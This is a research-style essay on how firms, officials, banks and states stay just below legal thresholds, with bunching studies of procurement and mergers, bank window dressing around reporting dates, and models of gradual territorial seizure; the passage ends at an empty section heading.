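Australian law generally forbids an investor from going above 20% of the votes in a listed company without making a takeover offer to the other shareholders or getting their approval. One exception lets an investor who has held at least 19% for six months buy more, as long as the new stake is no more than 3 percentage points above its level six months earlier.

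An investor who reaches exactly 20% today can therefore hold at most 20 + 3*k* per cent after *k* six-month periods. That is 23% after six months, 26% after a year and 50% after five years. A majority needs more than 50%, so the investor must wait five and a half years to get one. If the investor has already held 20% for six months, the investor can make the first purchase at once, and each of these times is six months shorter.

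Practical control can come much earlier. Changes to a company's constitution need 75% of the votes cast, so the investor can block them alone after one year, at 26%. If shareholders cast only 70% of all possible votes at a meeting, anyone with more than 35% can decide an ordinary resolution, including the election of directors. The investor passes that level after three years, at 38%.

Legislators deliberately left this gap, which lets large shareholders increase their stakes gradually without the expense of a full offer. The slow pace gives other investors time to react, but shareholders may never receive the higher price a buyer would normally have to offer for control.

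The limit applies to the combined votes of the investor and its associates, including people acting in concert with it over the company's affairs. Two allied funds with 10% each therefore share one allowance of 3 points. If nobody can prove the alliance, each can buy up to 20%, and together they would hold 40% without using the exception.

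## Statistical studies of contracts and mergers just below thresholds

Nobody can tell from one takeover at $49 million whether the buyer was avoiding a $50 million reporting threshold. But if far more buyers pay $49 million than $51 million, some of those just below the threshold were probably avoiding it. Economists measure this bunching to study avoidance that no prosecutor or court has examined. They have studied public contracts and mergers because both leave many records that include a value.

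### How economists measure bunching

Researchers sort contracts into narrow bands by value and count the contracts in each band. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, where avoidance would distort the counts. The curve estimates how many contracts would fall near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. The excess is the actual count just below the threshold minus this estimate.

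Suppose officials must hold an open competition for contracts above $100,000. The table shows the expected number of contracts in each of three bands and how two kinds of avoidance would change those numbers.

| Contract value | Expected | Officials undervalue 30 contracts | Officials split 15 contracts in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000–$100,000 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| $100,000–$110,000 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
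| $190,000–$200,000 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Undervaluing and splitting both produce an excess of 30 contracts, or 50%, just below the threshold. Undervaluing leaves a gap just above the threshold and does not change the total number of contracts. Splitting adds 15 contracts to the total and leaves a gap much higher up, where a researcher may not look for it.

If the officials instead cut each of the 15 large contracts into four, each piece would be worth about $48,000 and there would be no excess near $100,000. Looking for bunching therefore detects only people who stay just below the threshold, and would miss someone who deposits $4,000 in cash a day.

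Some bunching is also honest. A council that planned to spend $105,000 on a playground might leave out a swing and spend $98,000 to avoid a long tender. The counts would look the same if it had bought the whole playground and misstated the price. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what the council finally paid.

Another problem is that people tend to agree on round prices, such as $50 million, whether or not there is a threshold. The more convincing studies therefore use thresholds that governments introduced or moved.

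### The rules against splitting public contracts

Directive 2014/24/EU sets out how public authorities must award larger contracts. Article 5 forbids an authority to subdivide a purchase with the effect of keeping it outside the directive, unless it has objective reasons. It also forbids choosing a valuation method in order to avoid the directive. An authority that divides a purchase into lots must add up their values, although it may award some small lots under simpler rules if they make up no more than 20% of the total. It must base the value of goods and services it buys regularly on roughly a year of similar contracts.

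The EU's Court of Justice decides whether contracts belong together by asking whether they serve a single economic and technical function. In *Commission v Germany* (case C-574/10, 2012), the municipality of Niedernhausen had hired an engineering firm in stages to plan the renovation of a public hall and had valued each stage separately. The court held that the stages formed one purchase because they all served the renovation of the same building. Spreading the work out for budget reasons did not justify treating the stages separately.

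US federal law bars officials from dividing a purchase in order to use the simplified procedures for smaller ones. This is a purpose test, like the one in the US crime of structuring cash deposits. The EU ban on subdivision depends on the effect, which is easier to prove, but it has an exception for objective reasons, so some argument about motives remains.

Under both sets of rules, the officials who want to avoid a tender usually also estimate the value of the purchase, so they may not need to split it to stay below the threshold.

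### Czech contracts and anonymous owners

In July 2006, the Czech Republic began letting public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below new thresholds, as long as they invited at least five. Above the thresholds, they generally had to let any firm compete. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, especially in construction and services. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a firm with anonymous owners tripled.

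An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Its estimates imply that just below the threshold, officials awarded about four times as many construction contracts as expected, about twice as many service contracts and about 1.7 times as many goods contracts. The total excess was 1,364 contracts, or 11% of those awarded under the new procedure.

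There was no significant bunching at these values in 2005, before the reform, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the excess. Palguta and Pertold found less bunching, but still a large amount, when they used the earlier years for comparison instead of a smooth curve. They also checked whether public bodies just needed projects of about that size. If so, the excess should have moved up with construction prices, but in 2010 it was still at the legal threshold.

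Czech law already had an aggregation rule that required officials to estimate the value of a whole project rather than of each contract in it. The officials behind the excess of contracts just below the threshold had either divided projects in breach of this rule or given estimates that were too low. The counts do not show which, but underestimating was easy because officials made the estimates themselves.

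The anonymous winners are evidence of officials' motives. Czech companies could then issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates, so an official could secretly own a contractor. A wish to save paperwork would not explain why such firms won more often just below the threshold. But they won only 2.6% of all the contracts, so even with their share tripled just below the threshold, most winners there probably had traceable owners. Many officials may have had other reasons for avoiding an open competition.

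### Benefits from avoiding the rules

Officials may sometimes have good reasons to keep contracts below a threshold. Economists writing on VoxEU, a website for economic research, found many Italian public works contracts just below the thresholds for stricter procedures. Fewer firms bid for the manipulated contracts, but the works took less time, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and the repeat winners were financially safer firms. After a reform changed the threshold, officials manipulated fewer contracts and had less discretion, and the results got worse.

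Italy has unusually strict procurement rules, so its officials may have had more to gain by avoiding them. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) reviews this literature and classes the results of a US study by Carril as favourable and those of a Hungarian study by Szucs, like the Czech one, as unfavourable. One explanation it cites is that countries differ in the quality of their institutions. Bunching is therefore a sign that officials are avoiding a rule, but it does not show that the public is losing money.

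### Splitting and undervaluing in Colombia

Ivars and Olave Cruz tried to separate splitting from undervaluing, using about 120,000 contracts that Colombia's national government put out between 2018 and March 2024. Agencies must hold an auction for all of these purchases, but the auction becomes more complicated above each of two thresholds, which depend on the agency's budget. In 2019, the lower threshold was $7,112 for an agency with a budget just under $30.84 million and $11,430 for one with a slightly larger budget.

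The larger agency's contracts around $7,112 therefore suggest what the smaller agency would have bought without a threshold there. This comparison assumes that the two agencies have similar needs, but it does not depend on a smooth curve.

In the paper's example, an agency needs something that costs $7,250. It can put the value at $6,900, which the paper calls *contract shifting*, or split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000 each. Only the second is illegal in Colombia, but a simple bunching test would miss it because $4,000 is well below the threshold.

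At the lower threshold, the excess just below was 60% of the comparison group's contracts, and the shortfall just above was 57%. The two were nearly equal, so agencies mainly avoided the threshold by moving contracts below it without splitting them. At the upper threshold, the excess was 27% and the shortfall 48%, so many of the contracts missing from above the threshold did not reappear just below it. Ivars and Olave Cruz suggest that some agencies gave up on these purchases and that others split them.

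They also searched for split contracts directly. Their program linked contracts of the same type that the same agency had offered within seven days of each other, if their durations differed by less than seven days and their values were within 30% of each other. This test is much like the linking tests in law and has similar weaknesses. An official can defeat it by making the pieces unequal or waiting a month between them. It also links purchases that an agency had good reason to make separately, such as two similar batches of furniture bought in one week.

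The search worked poorly at the upper threshold, where it flagged more contracts in the comparison group than among the agencies that faced the threshold. Splitting to avoid the threshold would produce the opposite pattern. The comparison agencies may have been avoiding thresholds of their own, or the search may have flagged ordinary repeat purchases. The September 2025 version of the paper also omits some checks, including tests at false thresholds.

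At the lower threshold, manipulation had no clear effect on the number of bidders or on how often the same firms won. Final prices did not differ from the estimates either, so the agencies did spend less. Much of the shifting may therefore have been more like the council's cheaper playground than a false valuation.

The paper also models the official's choice. Each auction takes time and effort, so splitting is worthwhile only if the threshold is high enough for each piece to justify its own auction. In this model, raising a threshold makes splitting more common. That is a reason to check for splitting when governments raise thresholds, which they often do to reduce paperwork.

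### Mergers just below the US threshold

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied 19,886 deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They found about 40% more deals than expected just below the value at which companies must notify the US competition authorities. In the $2.5 million band just below the threshold, they counted 176 deals, 45% more than the 121 they expected. In the band just above, they counted 96 and expected 141.

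The notification threshold was initially $50 million, a round number, but it has changed every year since 2005. The excess of deals just below it moved with the threshold, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*. They found no excess at the following year's threshold, and none among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt from notification.

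Kepler and colleagues read the contracts for deals within 10% of the threshold to find out how buyers kept the value down. Deals just below the threshold more often included an *earnout*, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. The parties have some freedom in valuing an earnout, so they can use one to lower the stated price. Buyers of private companies also paid lower premiums just below the threshold, and they more often gave the seller's chief executive a job after the deal.

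This suggests undervaluation, in which the buyer still acquires the whole company in one deal but moves part of the payment into forms that count for less toward the threshold. A rule that adds up several purchases would not help because there is only one, so the authorities would need a stricter way of valuing it.

The effect is also small in absolute terms, at 55 excess deals over 19 years, or about three a year. But the researchers estimate that reviewing all the suspicious deals would have increased in-depth investigations by 4% to 6%. Many of the deals were between direct competitors. After such deals, profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after similar deals just above the threshold. The researchers also found higher shop prices, but that test included only one deal from just below the threshold.

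### Harm without bunching

Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied mergers between companies listed on a stock exchange. A listed company has a public share price, and its shareholders vote on the sale, so a buyer can't easily understate its value. They found no bunching below the threshold. Of 201 deals within $10 million of it, 104 were below and 97 above.

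The excess appears only where buyers can adjust the stated value. This suggests that they undervalue deals to avoid review rather than choose genuinely smaller targets, which they could also do with listed companies. The sample of 201 deals is small, though.

Aggarwal and Baxamusa nevertheless found that companies spent less on research, obtained fewer patents and invested less after unreported mergers than after reported ones. Their competitors also cut back. They concluded that having to notify the authorities discourages companies from using a merger to weaken competition. If they are right, a threshold can do harm even when no company arranges its deal to stay below it.

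Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a 2001 change in US law that raised the notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. Notifications fell by about 70%. Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notification. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Kepler and colleagues put his estimate at up to 324 extra mergers between competitors per year, about a hundred times the yearly excess in their own $2.5 million band. Most of these buyers did not need to adjust the size of their deals to avoid notification.

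Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not show how the additional mergers affected competition. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* notes that the same reform also removed a trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired. It compares the next two decades in industries that the reform affected more and less, and associates the reform with shifts towards same-industry deals, repeat buyers and larger deals. The shift towards larger deals is harder to explain as an attempt to stay small enough to avoid notice.

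Bunching studies are also limited to deals with a published value. Wollmann's follow-up paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, examined more than 123,000 US mergers from 1994 to 2011 and found that about 60% had no published value. After 2001, unpublished values became more common, and among these deals, mergers between competitors rose relative to other mergers. Some companies apparently withheld the value to avoid attracting attention. Buyers who undervalue a deal may be especially likely to withhold its value, in which case the true excess just below the threshold is larger than the measured one.

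### Dialysis clinics at $4 million each

In the US dialysis industry, a company can gain a local monopoly through a purchase far below the merger notification threshold. Patients with kidney failure need treatment several times a week, so they choose a clinic near home. A clinic costs only about $4 million, so with a threshold of $75 million, a company could buy a chain of 18 clinics without notifying anyone.

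*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) examined more than 4,300 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt from notification. The FTC almost always made companies sell clinics in local markets where a reportable purchase would have left one or two owners, but it almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly. Yet deal values did not bunch just below the notification threshold. Wollmann attributed this to the law against structuring a deal to avoid notification, which carries fines of more than $42,000 a day.

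He also considered whether companies were buying rivals in pieces. Only about 10% of the clinic purchases came from partial sales of chains, so splitting can't account for the main result. But in roughly 20 cases a large chain sold a single clinic to another large chain, and these sales increased local concentration unusually sharply. This would fit with chains selling their most sensitive clinics separately to avoid review, though 20 cases are too few to prove it.

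Dialysis patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86% after exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration, according to *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's 2026 Microeconomic Insights summary of the research. He estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger in the period would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out the companies' own filing costs. Dialysis may also be an extreme case because its markets are so small and new clinics find it hard to enter.

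### The missing test of aggregation rules

None of these studies isolates the effect of an aggregation rule. That would require a rule that changed while the threshold stayed the same, or two similar groups facing the same threshold under different counting rules. The Czech reform introduced new thresholds, and the US reform of 2001 raised an existing one. In Colombia, the thresholds differ between agencies, but the ban on splitting applies to all of them. The ban may be one reason Colombian officials mostly shift contracts instead of splitting them, but the data can't show how much they would split without it.

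Abolishing a threshold, as in Wollmann's dialysis estimate, lets the authorities see every deal, whereas a rule that adds purchases together lets them see only the deals it links. Buyers can also adapt to such a rule.

There is better evidence that such a rule could be useful. Asil, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Painful Bargaining*, studied the Texas anaesthesia purchases that the FTC challenged and 18 similar roll-ups, and found that series of small acquisitions raised prices. The areas involved contain 20% of the US population, according to NBER's *The Price of Consolidation*. A running total might have brought some of these purchases to the FTC's attention earlier.

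Australia's three-year total for mergers may eventually allow a direct test of how buyers respond to an aggregation rule. The total came into force in January 2026 together with compulsory notification, so comparing the years before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. The total leaves out targets with revenue below A$2 million. If repeat buyers close to their three-year limit start to favour targets just below that figure and other buyers do not, the difference would show how buyers respond to the aggregation rule itself.

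## Evidence of timing around lookback windows and reporting dates

A buyer can also stay under Australia's three-year total by waiting until earlier purchases no longer count toward it. Any rule that adds up acts over a period, or measures something on a set day, lets people plan around the dates. Much of the best evidence that people do this comes from banks, because supervisors can compare a bank's figures on a reporting date with those on other days.

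### What each kind of window allows

Suppose a bank's business day ends at 5 p.m. A customer deposits $9,000 in cash at 4:55 and another $9,000 at 5:05. The bank has received $18,000 in ten minutes, but under the one-business-day cash rule it counts the deposits separately. More generally, if a cap of *T* applies to each fixed period, a person can move up to 2*T* almost at once by splitting it between the end of one period and the start of the next.

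A *rolling window* covers the same length of time before each new act, so no stretch of that length can contain more than *T*. This prevents the burst but still allows *T* per window indefinitely. The EU's two-year merger rule and Australia's six-month takeover rule both allow this slow accumulation.

A *lifetime cap* counts every past act, so a person can't evade it by spreading acts out over time. A *decaying total* is a compromise between a lifetime cap and a lookback window. It shrinks by a fixed percentage each day before the new day's acts are added. If the total keeps a share λ of its value from one day to the next, a person can add at most (1 − λ)*T* every day without exceeding the limit *T*.

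The table applies each rule to cash deposits with a cap of $10,000, assuming 250 business days in a year. The last column shows when a grocer who deposits $4,000 every business day would exceed the cap.

| Rule | Most within a few minutes | Most in the first year | Grocer exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed business day | $20,000 | $2.5 million | Never |
| Rolling 24 hours | $10,000 | About $2.5 million | Never |
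| Total that decays by 10% each business day | $11,000 | $259,000 | Day 3 |
| Lifetime cap | $10,000 | $10,000 | Day 3 |

Under the decaying total, raising the cap to $40,000 would help the grocer, whose total approaches that amount but never reaches it. However, it would also let someone with no recent deposits put in $40,000 at once. The grocer would eventually reach any lifetime cap, and would reach even a $1 million cap after 250 business days.

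### Averages and random dates

Regulators often measure a bank's size on a known date, so a bank can look smaller by shrinking just before that date and growing again afterwards. Economists call this *window dressing*.

Suppose a bank cuts its assets by 20% for the last five of a quarter's 62 trading days. The quarter-end figure falls by 20%, but the daily average falls by only 1.6%. To lower the average by 20%, the bank would have to really shrink and stay smaller all quarter. An average of three month-end figures gives much less protection than a daily average because the bank can shrink on three known dates instead of one.

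After a quarter ends, a regulator could instead pick a random date from it to measure. The bank's five-day cut would have an 8% chance of covering that date. Over many quarters, random dates would give about the same result as daily averages. But in any one quarter, an honest bank might be measured on an unusually busy day.

Averages also hide brief peaks. A bank that doubles in size for one day raises its quarterly average by only 1.6%, and a randomly chosen reporting date would probably miss the peak. If the danger comes from the peak, the regulator needs to look at the highest daily figure.

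### Repo borrowing at the end of the quarter

In a *repo*, or repurchase agreement, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, so the deal works like a secured loan. Borrowing less through repos shrinks the bank's balance sheet and improves its leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total assets.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) uses confidential daily data from July 2008 to July 2014 on a $1.7 trillion part of the US repo market. On the last day of a quarter, borrowing was on average $169 billion, or about 10%, below its usual level for that quarter. Borrowing recovered about two-thirds of that drop on the next trading day.

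European banks accounted for $151 billion of the fall. US banks normally borrowed almost as much as European ones, but their borrowing fell by only $11 billion, a change too small to distinguish from chance. US banks had to disclose averages for the quarter as well as quarter-end figures, while non-US banks disclosed only quarter-end figures.

Munyan's tests count against the innocent explanation that repo borrowing falls at quarter-end because lenders need their cash, for example to repay investors who withdraw money to pay taxes. Withdrawals from money market funds, major lenders in this market, were less than a tenth of the fall in repo borrowing. The funds were also left with nearly $20 billion that they could not invest, and the interest rates they charged fell slightly, whereas a shortage of cash should have pushed rates up. A given lender lent about 14% less to European banks at quarter-end,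 but its lending to US banks did not change significantly.

These tests make a shortage of lenders very unlikely. They do not rule out weaker demand for credit at quarter-end from European banks' own clients, such as hedge funds. But European banks' borrowing did not fall at the end of other months, and banks with less capital cut more. Banks cut about $755 million more for each percentage point less capital they had relative to risk-weighted assets. A wish to report a better ratio would produce that pattern, but weak demand from clients would not obviously do so.

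Reporting rules may not be the whole explanation. In *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market*, a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister found that European banks pulled back at quarter-end while Japanese banks changed little, even though Japanese banks also report their leverage as a snapshot. Munyan did find a fall of about $9 billion among Japanese banks, but they were a small part of the market.

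### Lehman's Repo 105

The European banks seem to have actually reduced their borrowing for a few days. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, used an accounting device instead. In its "Repo 105" deals, it handed over securities worth about 5% more than the cash it received. It recorded these deals as sales although, as Munyan notes, it was still under contract to buy the securities back.

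Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed $38.6 billion from the balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008, and $50.4 billion at the end of the second. Valukas could also read internal emails about the purpose of the deals, whereas researchers who have only market data must infer it from which firms shrink their balance sheets, when they do so, and what they gain.

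### Year-end cuts by the largest banks

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, identifies *global systemically important banks* (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It scores each large bank on its share of global banking activity. A bank with a score of at least 130 basis points, or 1.3%, must hold extra capital equal to at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises with each 100-basis-point range of scores, called a bucket, so a bank whose score goes from 229 to 230 must hold another 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets in capital.

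Until a revision that took effect in 2021, ten of the twelve indicators in the G-SIB score, carrying 87% of the weight, were measured on the last day of the bank's financial year. In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) asked whether banks were exploiting this. In a 2019 version of their work on euro area banks, they estimated that year-end scores fell by 3 basis points among banks that report data for the assessment and by a further 8 among G-SIBs. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) found larger effects at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

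Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, extended the comparison to 166 EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020. They used supervisory data to estimate what each bank's score would have been at the end of every quarter. Scores fell by about 5 basis points at year-end across all banks, by another 4 among banks that report for the assessment, and by another 12 among G-SIBs. The total for G-SIBs was about 20 basis points, and for some banks it was more than 70.

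Up to 13 banks would have faced higher capital requirements at least once without the year-end fall. Three of them avoided being classed as G-SIBs, and the other ten were placed in a lower bucket. This saved about €31 billion of capital a year. Six banks dropped into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were back above the threshold by the end of the next quarter.

The count of 13 is uncertain because a score is a share of a world total that the Basel Committee calculates only once a year. If banks elsewhere also shrink in December, the missing quarterly totals are larger than a straight line between year-ends suggests, and the EU banks' scores between year-ends are lower than estimated. Garcia and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the world total falls by 15% in the last quarter, and still found 11 banks changing buckets. When they also estimated the year-end scores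 instead of using the official ones, the number fell to nine in the main calculation and five in the extreme case.

A general winter lull can't explain why G-SIBs cut more than other banks. G-SIBs that already faced a national capital requirement at least as high as the international one behaved no differently from other reporting banks. A lower score would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. But Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that taxes, deposit insurance contributions and trading partners' decisions could also contribute to the year-end fall.

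### Before and after the capital rule

In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) dealt with more of these alternatives by looking at years before the extra capital requirement took effect in 2016. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the world's largest banks, comparing 15 that were usually no more than 40 basis points below a bucket threshold with 55 that were above one or far from one.

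The main measure was the face value of privately traded derivatives, which is much larger than the money at risk. Before 2016, both groups reported year-end falls of about 5%. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold made larger year-end cuts, while the others continued as before. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimated the extra cut at 8 percentage points, or about €30 trillion in face value.

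The formula printed in the paper adds the fall before year-end to the rebound afterwards without halving the sum. If the researchers calculated the percentages that way, the true cuts are half as large and the €30 trillion figure should also be halved, but the two groups would still differ.

Seasonal demand and year-end taxes and levies are poor explanations for this result, because they would have to affect banks just below a threshold more than other banks, and begin doing so only when the capital rule took effect. However, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021, and the evidence for repos was weaker than for derivatives. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found a similar pattern in a global sample. G-SIBs cut about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year, especially if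 they were near a threshold or had a high capital surcharge.

US banks barely reduced their repo borrowing at quarter-end, when they also had to report averages, but their derivatives fell sharply at year-end, when the G-SIB score used a snapshot. The markets differ, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it counts against the idea that US banks are simply more scrupulous.

This is strong evidence that banks as a group respond to the rule. It does not prove what any one bank intended in a given December, although returning to a lower bucket five years in a row is hard to attribute to chance. Unlike prosecutors in structuring cases, supervisors do not need to prove intent, because they can change the measurement.

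### The move to averages

Some older evidence suggests that using averages reduces window dressing. According to Garcia and colleagues, a 1992 study by Allen and Saunders found that US banks' window dressing of capital ratios largely disappeared after regulators used quarterly averages more. In 2019 the Basel Committee told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar deals alongside the quarter-end figures for their leverage ratios, but it kept using year-end data for G-SIB scores.

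In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing G-SIB scores on averages over the reporting year, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing*. It asked banks about daily, month-end and quarter-end averaging and preferred daily, Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports. Munyan had warned that averaging month-end figures for the leverage ratio would probably just make banks window dress more often.

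According to the Basel Committee, the 2025 assessment still used figures from the end of the 2024 financial year. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing, along with a consultation on the wider scoring method. No calendar year-end has passed since then, so there is no before-and-after evidence yet.

US regulators have proposed replacing the 31 December snapshot with daily or monthly averages, and Onepoint's *Basel III Endgame* predicts that this will end the year-end cuts permanently. That is plausible for daily averages, but less so for indicators that use month-end figures. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its G-SIB rules at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

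Averaging requires banks to collect and check more data. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* points out that averaging could also make year-end repo markets calmer but reduce how much banks are willing to lend or trade. A bank that scores 225 at year-end but averages 240 would have to hold more capital or stay smaller throughout the year.

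## Historical data and models of gradual territorial seizure

Bank supervisors can respond to year-end cuts by changing how they measure a bank, but states have no such supervisor. If a government takes a neighbour's land a little at a time, no court can force it to give the land back, so the neighbour has to add up the losses itself and decide when to resist.

Political scientists call each step in salami tactics a *fait accompli*. One state takes a limited gain without permission and bets that its opponent will accept the loss rather than escalate.

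### From Budapest to Berlin

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian politics in the late 1940s. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) recounts that Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader, claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". His main target was the Smallholders' Party, then the country's leading party. Rákosi called its right wing fascist until the party expelled it, then did the same to the centre. Eventually, only politicians willing to work with the Communists remained. The historian Norman Stone thought one of Rákosi's opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer, may have coined the phrase.

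In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. He compared a state that tests its rival to a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and his parents never find a moment that clearly calls for punishment.

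Schelling thought that commitments erode in this way because no government can define in advance every act it will resist. It won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across the border, so some violations fall below the threshold for a response, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. An opponent can test it with a small trespass. If it meets resistance, the opponent calls the trespass an accident and withdraws. If it doesn't, the opponent has a precedent and can go further next time. In effect, the defender's lookback window covers only the latest act, because each loss it accepts becomes part of the status quo.

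### A model with ten slices

Suppose a territory consists of ten pieces, each worth 1 to the defender, and a military response would cause the defender losses worth 3. No single piece is worth a response, since the defender would lose 3 to save 1. If it reasons this way ten times, it loses the whole territory, worth 10.

But a defender who knew that all ten seizures were coming, and that one response would end them, would respond at once and accept a loss of 3 to save 10. Small slices therefore make the tactic work only if each response protects just one piece or the defender is unsure whether the challenger will come back.

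Suppose one response ends the seizures, and let *p* be the defender's estimate of the probability that an unopposed challenger will take every remaining piece rather than stop. Responding to the first seizure saves that piece and, on average, another 9*p*. This is better than never responding if 1 + 9*p* is greater than 3, so *p* must be above 22%. The table repeats the calculation for later seizures.

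| Seizure | Most that a response can save | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 22% |
| 4th | 7 | 33% |
| 7th | 4 | 67% |
| 8th | 3 | Response never worth more than it costs |

Each seizure gives the defender more evidence of the challenger's ambitions but leaves it with less to save.

The defender could also wait for one more seizure before deciding. If a second seizure proved that the challenger wanted everything, the defender would have lost only one piece by waiting and would respond with nine still to save. A challenger therefore has good reason to make each seizure look as if it could be the last.

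A cumulative red line is an aggregation rule for this situation. The defender announces that it will count every loss from now on and respond to the fourth. A challenger who believes this stops after three, so the defender loses 3 instead of 10.

Whether the challenger believes the threat depends largely on what the defender could recover by responding. If the defender could win back all four pieces, it would gain 4 at a cost of 3, so it would have reason to respond. If it could save only the fourth, the earlier losses would not affect its choice, and it would respond only if it thought the chance of further seizures was above 33%. A tax court that joins the steps of a scheme can tax the whole series at once, but a government may struggle to recover the first three pieces if they now hold an airstrip and a garrison, which would also raise the cost of responding.

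A defender can make the threat more believable by staking its reputation on it. If the defender would lose more than 2 in credibility by backing down, it would respond even to save a single piece. Schelling warned, however, that a government that makes solemn promises about every small place weakens all of those promises. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* describe a scenario in which Soviet forces take West Berlin through border clashes, troop movements and a closed corridor, none of them clearly an invasion. The American threat had to work against such gradual steps, but it also had to be one that Americans would want to carry out.

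Robert Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) models a declining state that doesn't know how much its adversary wants. Concessions may satisfy an adversary with limited aims, but an ambitious one will take them and want more. In Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), a state can seize territory and leave its opponent to decide whether to fight for it.

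Maass adds the possibility that retaliation fails, and lets the defender choose punishments short of war. If a response in the ten-piece example works only half the time and otherwise saves nothing, the defender would need to estimate *p* at above 56%, rather than 22%, before responding to the first seizure.

### 112 seizures and 13 successful threats

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, collected data on how states have gained territory since the First World War. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) reports that between 1918 and 2016 states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, without first winning it by threats. Public threats led another state to give up territory only 13 times. Since 1945 the figures are 82 and 2, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*

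The 112 cases include 28 in which the victim immediately tried to take the land back, leaving 84 initial seizures. Altman left out attempts to conquer whole countries, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In his lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), he classifies attempts to take a small part of a country as faits accomplis and attempts to take all of it as brute force. He therefore infers a state's strategy from the size of its target. This is a sensible shortcut, but it will misclassify a state that takes a small area and is fully prepared to fight a war over it.

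The count also includes only public threats, so it leaves out cases in which a government gives up land after a private warning or because it can see troops gathering at the border. The true number of coerced cessions is probably higher than 13, though hidden threats would have to be very common to close the gap.

The data count single seizures rather than sequences, which is a more serious limitation for studying salami tactics. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 counts the same as one step in a long campaign. The figures show that limited seizures are common, but not how often they add up to a large gain. The data also leave out seizures that a government considered and abandoned, which are the cases where deterrence worked.

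Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that before 1945 states often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman concludes that states are no less willing to take territory than before, but are less willing to risk war for it.

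Gradual territorial seizure looks like the behaviour of officials who keep contracts just below a tender threshold. The evidence is weaker, however, because no law sets how large a seizure must be to cause a war, so researchers cannot count cases on either side of a known threshold.

States also misjudge what they can seize without starting a war. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and he argues that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

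*Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) offers one reason for such mistakes. It argues that states rarely seize small areas for the value of the land, and often do so because military officers want to be seen taking territory to advance their careers. The ten-piece model treats each state as a single calculating player. If Altman and Lee are right, an officer may gain from a seizure that harms the country, and nobody may plan to take the other nine pieces. A cumulative red line would then deter the officer only if the government could control him.

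### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

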